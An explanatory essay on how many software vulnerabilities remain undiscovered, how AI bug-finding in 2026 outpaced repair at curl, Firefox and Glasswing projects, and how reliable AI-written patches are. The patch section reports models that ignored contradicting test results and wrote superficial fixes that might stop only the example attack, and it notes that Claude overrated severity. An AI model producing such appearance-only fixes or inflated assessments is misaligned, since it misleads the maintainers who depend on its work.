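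The two results are compatible, because Android's developers changed languages and most projects did not. But many vulnerabilities are not memory errors. GitHub's other data cover more than 45,000 active projects that use shared packages for JavaScript, Python, Java, PHP, Ruby or .NET, all of which are largely memory-safe. Such a project still had a 59% chance of receiving a security alert within a year about a package it relied on.

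Memory-safe languages don't prevent a program from doing the wrong thing with valid data. The calendar app would still send its reminders an hour late if it were written in Rust. Stopping a program when it hits an error is not always safe, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed.

These limits are a reason not to rewrite all old code at once. A rewrite in Rust would remove most memory-safety faults, but it would also replace code that people have repaired for years with new code that could contain other kinds of mistakes. If old vulnerabilities decay at the rate Google estimates, its developers can get much of the benefit by using Rust only for new code.

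## Is the supply of undiscovered bugs running out?

Estimates of how quickly old vulnerabilities disappear are based on those that somebody eventually found, so they don't show how many remain undiscovered. Nobody can count undiscovered bugs directly, but if the supply were running low, different searchers should keep finding the same bugs, and each new bug should take more work to find than the last.

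### Estimating the total from overlap

Suppose two teams search a program independently. Team A finds 100 bugs, team B finds 80, and 8 bugs are on both lists. Team A has therefore found 8 of B's 80 bugs, or 10%. If B's bugs are a fair sample of all the bugs in the program, A has found about 10% of those as well, so the total is about 1,000:

- estimated total = 100 × 80 / 8 = 1,000

The teams found 172 different bugs between them, which leaves about 828 undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. By chance, the teams could have had 4 or 14 bugs in common instead of 8, which would have changed the estimated total from 1,000 to 2,000 or about 570.

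A more serious problem is that searchers tend to look in the same places. Suppose the program has 1,000 bugs, of which 100 are easy to find and 900 are hard. Team A finds 50 of each kind and team B finds 40 of each kind. They can expect to share 20 of the easy bugs (50 × 40 / 100) but only about 2 of the hard ones (50 × 40 / 900). With an overlap of 22, the formula gives a total of about 360, little more than a third of the true number. Bugs that neither team's methods could find do not affect the estimate. The formula can also overestimate the total, because two teams that divide the code between them will share few bugs even if hardly any are left.

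### How often do two people find the same vulnerability?

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many had come from at least two different parties:

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once | Rediscovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
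| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These rates are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a vulnerability once a patch is public. Records are also incomplete. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish company found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only the researcher. On the other hand, some of the searchers were probably not independent, since researchers watch what well-known bug hunters are working on and may then search the same part of a program. The rate also varied with severity at Bugcrowd, a company that runs rewards programs for reporting bugs, where it was 16.9% for the most severe bugs and 28.1% for the next level down.

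*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's study at the American research organisation RAND, found much less overlap. It used data on 207 exploits, or working methods of attack, from a private group that the researchers treated as a stand-in for a government agency. The exploits used zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker. Outsiders found and published 0.87% of the vulnerabilities in the collection over 90 days, 5.7% in a typical year and 40% over the full 14 years. By contrast, Herr and his coauthors found that people had rediscovered 9.5% of Chrome's vulnerabilities and 20.2% of Android's within three months.

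Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Herr and colleagues counted matches between any two parties, while RAND compared one private collection with public knowledge. If a foreign intelligence agency had found the same vulnerability and kept it secret, RAND's comparison would have missed the match. Ablon accepts that comparing several private collections would be better.

The vulnerabilities also differed, because people who report bugs to a maker will send in almost anything serious, whereas a group that builds exploits wants vulnerabilities that work in an attack and that others are unlikely to find. RAND's method may have further increased the share of hard-to-find vulnerabilities. After each interval, the researchers dropped the vulnerabilities that had become public and carried the rest forward, so the older part of the collection consisted of those that had already escaped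 notice for years.

Neither rate gives a reliable total. If outsiders find 5.7% of a fair sample in a year, the total number of vulnerabilities should be about 18 times the number outsiders find that year. But if the private collection consists mostly of vulnerabilities that are hard to find, outsiders have found a larger share of the ordinary ones and the total is smaller. Ablon therefore says the low rate could mean either that vulnerabilities are plentiful or that they are hard to find. Herr and colleagues describe a simulation, presented by the bug-reporting company HackerOne with researchers at Harvard and MIT, in which rediscovery fell from 9% in immature software to less than 1% in mature software. Rediscovery could therefore be low even when few bugs remain, if those bugs are hard for everyone to find.

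### What the next bug costs

Fuzzing gives cleaner evidence about the effort needed to find bugs, because researchers can measure exactly how much searching a computer has done. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs. More machines found the same bugs much faster. In a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But the number of additional vulnerabilities rose only with the logarithm of the number of machines. If doubling the machines turns up one more bug, finding a second in the same time takes four times the original number of machines, and a third takes eight times.

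Böhme and Falk estimated the results for thousands of machines by treating a long fuzzing run on one machine as a short run on many. They assumed that the machines could share their results without any overhead, so finding new bugs would take more machines in practice than they estimated.

To explain the result, they use a simple model. If pᵢ is the chance that a random input triggers fault i, then

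- expected number of faults found after n inputs = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Ten million inputs will almost certainly expose a fault that one input in a million triggers, but they have only a 1% chance of exposing a fault that one input in a billion triggers. If each tenfold range of rarity contains about the same number of faults, as in the 1/t model of mature software, every tenfold increase in inputs exposes about the same number of new faults.

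Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding anything. Google then runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzers and 250 million machines would find at most about five more in a month. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines would find even one at 15% or less, which seems too low. Doubling the number of machines is 15% of the way to a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it should yield 15% of five bugs, or 0.75 on average. Even so, a defender who has fuzzed a program heavily has little to fear from an attacker who runs the same fuzzer somewhat longer.

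A search that has only stalled can also appear to be complete. When Böhme and Falk ran a fuzzer on libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, the amount of new code it reached jumped unexpectedly. They extended the run to three months and found two phases of steady logarithmic progress.

### Estimating what more testing would reveal

A tester whose fuzzer has found nothing for a week has to decide whether to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed in a rainforest. Each input is like a caught animal, and each distinct program behaviour, such as a path through the code, is like a species. The most useful clue is the number of species seen exactly once. If nearly every species seen so far has appeared many times, there is probably little left to find, but many single sightings suggest that other rare species are still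 missing.

The usual estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, is

- chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared once. If 40 paths have each appeared once in 10 million inputs, the chance is about four in a million. A related formula estimates the number of unseen behaviours as at least f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number that have appeared twice. If 10 paths have appeared twice, the fuzzer has missed at least about 80.

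*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies this to errors. If no input has yet caused an error, any error would be new, so f₁/n also estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes an error.

Böhme tested the approach with 8.2 months of fuzzing on six security-critical programs. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the runs got longer, even though the fuzzer favoured inputs similar to those that had worked before, a bias that standard ecological methods do not account for.

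Even a tiny chance of finding a vulnerability per input can matter when there are many inputs. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants that chance to be below one in 100 million. At the time, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for some 50 projects, or about 200 billion per project. At that volume, a program that just met the client's standard could hit a vulnerability 2,000 times a day. An estimate of this chance also applies only to the inputs that the fuzzer generates, and an attacker may use quite different ones.

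### What happens when new searchers arrive

If every search method has its own blind spots, adding a different method should help more than running an old one for longer. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. *Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Black-Box Mutational Fuzzing* (2016) analysed 60,000 fuzzing runs and 363 distinct bugs, and found that the chance of finding a bug varied enormously, with many bugs found only rarely. This gives a reason to expect that software makers, friendly researchers and criminals will find different vulnerabilities too.

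Bug bounty programs, in which organisations pay outsiders for reporting bugs, provide some direct evidence. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 of them on HackerOne. The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. But individuals ran out of bugs much sooner, and within a program a researcher was about a seventieth as likely to find a tenth bug as a first. Maillart and colleagues think that each person brings particular skills and habits, finds the bugs that suit them, and then makes little further progress.

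The effect of adding researchers may be smaller than these figures suggest, because programs with many easy bugs or high rewards presumably attract more people. Across the 35 programs, discoveries fell roughly as 1/t^0.4 after launch, so a program ten times as old received about 40% as many reports. This decline is weak evidence that bugs are running out, because part of it came from researchers moving on. Existing programs received fewer reports in months when more new programs opened.

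AI models are a new way to search for bugs, and in Firefox they found many that years of fuzzing had missed. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and a search with the newer Claude Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but at least 271 vulnerabilities had remained after the fuzzing and the earlier model's search.

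High prices for exploits showed that reliable, secret methods of attack were scarce, but they were weak evidence of how many individual bugs were left. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a broker that in 2024 reportedly offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit and $5 million to $7 million for one that worked on iPhones. Prices had multiplied as makers hardened their products, and a single exploit may require several vulnerabilities and months of expert work.

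### Could defenders find every bug?

Mozilla's Bobby Holley takes the Firefox results as a sign that defenders can win. He argues that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one vulnerability and can spend months of expert labour finding it, while defenders have to protect everything. That advantage shrinks if AI makes every discoverable bug easy to find. He reports that Mythos Preview can find every category of vulnerability that people can, at every level of complexity. He also says that the team has seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, so he doubts that future models will uncover bugs that people cannot understand. People designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it. He concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all.

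Knowing that the number of bugs is finite doesn't help defenders much, because 300 and 300,000 are both finite. Holley's comparison with human experts is more informative, but it is about the kinds of bug a model can find, and a model might find bugs of every kind and still miss half of all bugs. Later vulnerability reports could test whether the model found nearly everything. If it had, almost every vulnerability that outsiders later reported in Firefox would be in code written since the search.

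Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposes such a test for curl. If tools have found nearly all the old vulnerabilities, the age of newly reported ones should drop towards zero, because only recent mistakes are left. The number of bug fixes should fall too. In April 2026 neither had started to fall, and the latest release contained 282 fixes from 49 days of work. Stenberg concludes that curl was not close to zero bugs, but stresses that one project is weak statistical evidence and that the number of fixes might rise before it falls.

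The AI scan of curl in November found dozens of real problems, so the supply of undiscovered bugs had not run out by then. But none was a serious vulnerability, so those may be getting rarer.

Age is a weak measure, partly because Stenberg averages over every vulnerability ever reported in curl, a total of 188 by April. If the first 180 had an average age of seven years and the next eight were all brand new, the average would fall only to 6.7 years, even though the tools had done exactly what Holley predicts.

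Measuring the age of only the most recently found bugs would help, but it could still mislead. When a better tool first searches old code, it finds many old bugs, so the average age rises just as people are removing them fastest. In a program that nobody changes any more, every remaining bug gets a year older each year, and the last one found may be the oldest. The average age can also fall while old bugs remain, if developers check every new change with AI and stop searching the old code. It would be more informative to search the same old code repeatedly with equal effort and count the additional bugs found each time. A newer model should also search the code, in case the earlier model has found all the bugs it can but others remain.

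Stenberg also says that curl now receives very detailed duplicate reports, which he attributes to reporters' use of AI. These duplicates may be weaker evidence that few bugs remain than the overlap formula suggests, because two people who give the same code to the same model are close to being a single searcher. They would often report the same bugs even if the model had missed most of the bugs in the code.

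### What the proof of infinite vulnerabilities establishes

Holley's claim that defects are finite seems to conflict with a mathematical proof published the same year. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos wrote a 622-line program, the Vulnerability Factory, that starts with 11 deliberate vulnerabilities. Each time someone runs it, it writes and loads a new module containing five more. After k runs it has

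- 11 + 5k vulnerabilities

The program can produce infinitely many modules, because enough runs will exceed any limit. The modules differ in details like the size of the memory area that an attacker can overflow, and a programmer could patch one without touching the others. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that each vulnerability would therefore qualify for its own CVE entry.

They anticipate the objection that all the copies share one cause, and reply that the catalogue's rules count flaws in separate components separately. This answers how to number the flaws, but the shared cause still matters for repair, because a programmer could end the supply with one change, by deleting the part of the program that writes new modules.

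Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos also say that their proof resolves the debate over whether vulnerabilities are dense or sparse. The proof shows that infinitely many vulnerabilities are possible across all software. But Geer was asking whether fixing one more vulnerability makes a real program noticeably safer, and a program designed to produce vulnerabilities provides no evidence about that. They also accept that people may be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program, so the proof does not contradict Holley.

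In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring and Illari (2023) make the stronger claim that undiscovered vulnerabilities in software in use are "essentially unlimited in practice". They draw on the theory of computation, including Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never writing outside its own memory.

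The theorem rules out a perfect bug-finder for all programs, but engineers can still prove that a particular program lacks a particular kind of fault. They are more likely to succeed if the program was written to be understood, and Holley relies on this for Firefox too. He warns that AI may increasingly write code that people cannot follow. Bugs could then become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve, and he considers it essential to keep browsers and operating systems understandable to people.

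## Did repair keep up when AI made bugs cheap to find?

Finding a serious vulnerability in well-tested software used to take an expert weeks or months. In 2026, AI models made it so easy that some projects received several times as many reports as before, while the number of people who could repair the bugs grew much more slowly. The year therefore works as a natural experiment, an unplanned event that changes one condition and leaves most others roughly the same. It is an imperfect one, because AI can also write patches and some projects gained new helpers.

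### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from May, reports that they found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. No public count shows how many they repaired. But Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes how many of those findings have reached each stage on the way to a patch.

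Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate, the first stage, as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced. Outside security firms try to reproduce some candidates and write reports on the real ones for the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for everything. It counts a bug as patched once a fix is added to the project's code after the report, even if few users have installed it.

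Anthropic (2026) published the first set of figures on May 22. The most recent set, from Anthropic (2026), is dated November 2:

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
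| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported bugs without a patch tripled. Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. On Bernstein's measure, which is the number of problems closed per hundred that arrive, they would score 15. Their pace also changed little, since Anthropic had counted 421 patches by early September, which implies between 20 and 27 a week both before and after. At 23 a week, they would need almost four years to clear November's backlog even if Anthropic sent them no more reports.

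Some of that backlog will never need a patch, because unchecked reports may be wrong and maintainers may decide that a real bug is not worth fixing. Anthropic also misses some repairs, because developers often fix a vulnerability without announcing it. In May, Anthropic said the number was also low because most reports were still within the 90 days that finders customarily allow before publishing the details.

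By November the early reports were all more than five months old, so that reason no longer applied to them. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 bugs reported by May, only 39% would have been fixed. The true share may be higher, since some of the early reports turned out to be duplicates, but waiting longer did not solve the problem.

Maintainers seem to have dealt with the worst bugs first. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported bugs that Anthropic counted as high or critical (14%), and 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Anthropic says that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched bugs, so, like the average repair time in Debian, it can stay short while the backlog grows. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

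Candidate bugs also wait for review before they are reported. By November, outside firms had yet to review about 31,600 candidates, and new ones were appearing more than three times as fast as the firms could review them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. The service, OSS Scanner, lets projects volunteer for free scans and check the results themselves, which moves some of the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers.

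### The dispute over how many bugs were fixed

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, gives a much harsher account. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, counts just 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. By its count, fixes have risen by 15 since early September, while findings have risen by almost 12,000.

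The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of every finding that the company has reported or plans to report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the ledger with the dashboard and concluded that the ledger marks 217 of the 629 patched bugs as fixed. The ledger's totals support this. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, lists 4,866 entries as reported but not fixed. Adding the 217 gives 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. The two sources therefore seem to cover the same bugs, and the ledger still lists about 400 patched ones as unfixed.

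In June, VulnCheck pointed out that the ledger listed 27 fixes while the dashboard showed 88 security advisories. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger in September and 421 on the dashboard. The dashboard's count then rose by 208 while the ledger's rose by 15, so the ledger's small rise probably reflects Anthropic's record-keeping more than the pace of repair. Dividing fixes by all 37,966 findings also understates the maintainers' performance, because most of those findings had never reached them.

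Other parts of the criticism are better supported. Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, a total of 28%. The company says 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but this figure covers only 17% of the candidates and includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix. Claude also overrates severity, which makes it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

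Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck's article ends with an advertisement for its own products. This may explain the article's tone, but it doesn't make the figures wrong. He also has a commercial interest, because he runs a smaller AI bug-finding service. He says the service checks every finding before reporting it, and that projects have fixed the bugs in 80% of its 120 reports.

### Firefox and curl

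Mozilla coped with far more reports than most projects receive. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers began by validating each Firefox bug by hand. While they were checking and submitting the first one, Claude Opus 4.6 produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then told them to send everything in bulk. They submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in its next release. Two versions later, Firefox 150 included the 271 fixes from the Mythos search.

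Mozilla employs engineers who know Firefox's code and can release a new version themselves. The Firefox team also said it could trust the reports because each came with a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the problem and a proposed patch. Companies repairing their own software have also been quick. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says these repairs went faster than open-source ones in large part because the customers were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Nobody has published an independent check of how well the customers' patches work.

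The curl project is much smaller. In September 2025 it had a security team of seven and received three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Most of the reports were wrong, and the team dismissed them quickly. Before the middle of 2026 it was getting more than one a day, and the reports were much better. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg writes that he was spending almost all his working time on them, and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. His *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026 reports that about ten arrived each day for several days that month, around twenty times the rate of a year earlier.

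One of the autumn reports, from Anthropic, described the first high-severity vulnerability found in curl since 2023. The first Mythos scan of the program, in the spring, had found only one low-severity problem. The curl team shipped its next release after six weeks instead of the usual eight, with fixes for 24 vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for October 16, 2026 explains that he also had to backport fixes to three older versions, which took 55 separate patches. Linux distributions and makers of other products that include curl then have to pass the new code on to their own users.

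Later that month, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that reporters should publish low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities on curl's public bug tracker, so that outsiders could help judge and repair them. He concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. The curl team also limited each contributor to two open proposals for changes. Its stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability saves work too, because every official vulnerability needs an advisory and a catalogue entry, but it lowers the number of recorded vulnerabilities without changing the code.

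These measures have let curl more or less keep up. The team fixed 30 of the 41 real problems from Anthropic's November scan within two weeks. On December 5, four days before the next release, it had 19 vulnerabilities ready to announce. Anthropic had just sent another 25 findings, all of low severity, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for December 5, 2026 explains that the team had put them off until after the release. It also reports that more programmers will contribute to curl in 2026 than in any earlier year. Stenberg thinks many of them rely on AI for help and confidence. They add to curl's capacity, but he has to spend more time reviewing what they send.

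Stenberg works on curl full-time, and support contracts pay for some of his colleagues to do the same, so curl is not a typical volunteer project. Anthropic sent reports to 680 projects, and any project whose only maintainer has another job could not have fixed 30 bugs in a fortnight.

### How good are patches written by AI?

An obvious response to a shortage of repairers is to have AI do the repairs. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports one of the most detailed tests of this, called FLAWED. The researchers chose six very recent vulnerabilities in programs such as the Linux kernel and Chrome. Each fix required changes in several places. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, explains in an interview by Bressers, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026), that they chose recent bugs because a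 model may have seen the official fix for an older one during training, which would make it look better at repair than it is.

Two models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability. That was 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three technical set-ups, or 6,480 in all. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause of the bug or the right way to fix it, as a hurried developer's might. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch. The rest came out as follows:

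| Outcome | Share of patches |
| --- | --- |
| Removed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Removed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%, but correct guidance raised the share of clean fixes only to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reports that the models often followed wrong instructions even when their test results contradicted them. It also reports a 50.4% success rate for models with no guidance, which is hard to reconcile with the 31% unless the two figures are based on different definitions of success.

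Many patches failed in the way Gu and colleagues described, by handling only some of the inputs that trigger the fault. One of the six vulnerabilities, in a tool called Spring AI, let an attacker's text reach a component that would run it as code. The right repair was to replace that component with a restricted one. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text instead, which might stop the example attack but still let a differently written attack reach the component. More than a third of the patches that did remove a vulnerability had a similar weakness.

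These failure rates are far above the 15% to 24% that Yin and colleagues found for fixes to operating systems, but developers had already reviewed and released those fixes, while the AI patches were first drafts. Each draft cost between $2 and $3. If 26% of drafts are good, a developer needs about four on average to get one good patch, for roughly $10. Identifying the good patch costs more than generating the drafts. For some bugs all four may be bad, because success varied widely between the six bugs.

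The researchers picked the six bugs for their difficulty, so we can't infer a general success rate from them. 1Password also acknowledges criticism that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers 63 vulnerabilities and reports better results. An AI system from 2025 correctly patched 33 of them (52%), and the best systems of early 2026 patched about 45 (71%). Team Atlanta ran each system only once because people had to judge the patches by hand.

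Better checking should help. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend giving the model tools that test whether the original bug still occurs and whether the program's existing tests still pass. They say this dramatically improves the patches, but they still want maintainers to review each one as they would a stranger's. Such tools would catch many of the plain failures in FLAWED, but they would probably miss the flaws in patches like those for Spring AI, which can pass a test based on the original attack.

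The curl project found that some of the patches that came with the November scan were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. One report's suggested change would have replaced correct code with code that had the vulnerability the report described.

### Sending fewer reports, with fixes

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried putting more work into each report before sending it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which the two companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that after GitHub removed duplicates, seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix, which took about two days per project. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed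 55 of the 99 bugs, but only 14 of the fixes were in a released version.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, also sends patches with its reports. Its tally for 70 codebases can be set beside the others:

| Source of the reports | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's November scan of curl, after two weeks | 45 | 30 | 67% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% |
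| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Anthropic's reports to 680 projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

This comparison is rough because the reports differ in age and severity, and the pilot's six projects had all received money from a GitHub security fund. Still, the ranking suggests that checking reports and drafting patches help but don't fully explain the differences in the share fixed. The curl reports had no outside check and often no usable patch, yet curl fixed the largest share, apparently because it had experienced people with time to work on them.

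Careful checking is also slow. At two days per project, a team like Microsoft's would need more than five working years to cover the 680 projects Anthropic has written to. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that just reading and understanding an ordinary security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, Anthropic's reports, which average seven or eight per project, would take a day at most to read. The strain that maintainers describe probably comes from reports being concentrated on well-known projects, other people sending AI findings at the same time, and the repairs themselves.

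### Did attackers use the delay?

Known attacks on these bugs are rare so far. By November VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and had evidence that attackers had used two of them. One, in the publishing platform Ghost, lets someone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that most of the findings are of little use to attackers, which fits the curl project's experience of bugs that hardly anyone could trigger.

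The count of two covers only vulnerabilities that are already public, so it leaves out most of the 4,458 that maintainers had not patched. Details of those are still largely secret, and an attack on one might go unnoticed or look like something else. The count also does not separate attacks made before a patch was available from attacks on people who had not installed one. It is therefore reasonable evidence against a wave of attacks in 2026, but weak evidence that the delay in patching is safe.

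Keeping an unpatched bug secret protects users only until someone else finds it. By September, Garrity had found 18 bugs in the ledger that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were evidently finding some of the same bugs.

Attackers also need less time than they used to. In March Ben Asher and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn the Firefox bugs it had found into working attacks. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two that worked, and only with some of the browser's defences removed. By May Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview built an attack on wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would let someone forge a bank website's certificate.

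Publishing a fix can also help others find and exploit bugs. Stenberg writes that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities and their patches, "an army of AI-using researchers" searches the patches for omissions and the rest of the code for similar mistakes. Attackers can do the same. People who find bugs usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give users time to install it, but the patch itself can reveal them. Anthropic therefore advises developers to issue patches faster and organisations to spend less time testing them before installation, although less testing also makes a bad fix more likely to get through.

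## What is a bug in a machine-learned system, and how is it repaired?

A curl developer who receives a good bug report can find the lines responsible, change them and rerun the tests. Developers of a machine-learned system usually have no such lines to change. The behaviour of a large language model, the kind of system behind today's AI assistants, comes from billions of numbers set during training.

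### Failure as a matter of chance

Suppose the calendar app gains an assistant, built on a language model, that turns messages into appointments. On a Wednesday, a user types "lunch with Ana next Friday", meaning the Friday of the following week, and the assistant schedules the lunch for two days later. This is a failure for that user, but English speakers disagree about what "next Friday" means, and someone else would have found the date correct. The makers have no specification that settles which date is correct, and they could hardly write one for everything people might type.

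If the user sends the same message again, the assistant may choose the other Friday. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, then usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. Developers can make it always pick the most likely one, which removes most of this variation, but rewording the message slightly may still change the answer. Language models are deep neural networks, and the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) says that in such networks generally, a small change in the input can have a large effect on the output.

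For the assistant, each input x has its own chance of failure, q(x), as well as its frequency, p(x), so

- failure rate = Σ p(x) × q(x), over every input x

For an ordinary program, q(x) is always either 0 or 1. A repair to a learned system lowers q(x) for some inputs, though rarely to zero, and may raise it for others.

This makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. If the assistant picks the wrong Friday one time in ten, it will still get ten tries in a row right 35% of the time without any repair. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 1%, testers need about 300 successes in a row. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to older and newer versions of two language models, ten times each. Testing each version only once would have missed 42% of the questions where performance had reliably changed, and flagged a change on 25% of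 the questions where it had not.

In a machine-learned system, a "fault" can still mean a kind of input on which the system fails more often than its makers will accept. But the number of faults then depends on how people describe them. Failures on "next Friday" could be one fault, or part of a larger one covering all relative dates. A count of open bugs is therefore even weaker evidence here than for ordinary software.

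### Ordinary bugs around the model

A model also runs on a lot of ordinary software, which has ordinary bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, but this rose to 16% in the worst hour after engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. Another bug inserted Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers.

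The remaining bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and it sometimes dropped the most likely next word from the list of options. Anthropic's engineers had been working around a related problem since December 2024. In August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the deeper bug. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

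Users could not distinguish these problems from a change in the model itself. Their complaints varied by platform and looked like random deterioration. Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem in spring 2026. According to Willison (2026), the models did not cause it. One change was supposed to clear a model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug also cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from the normal variation in feedback.

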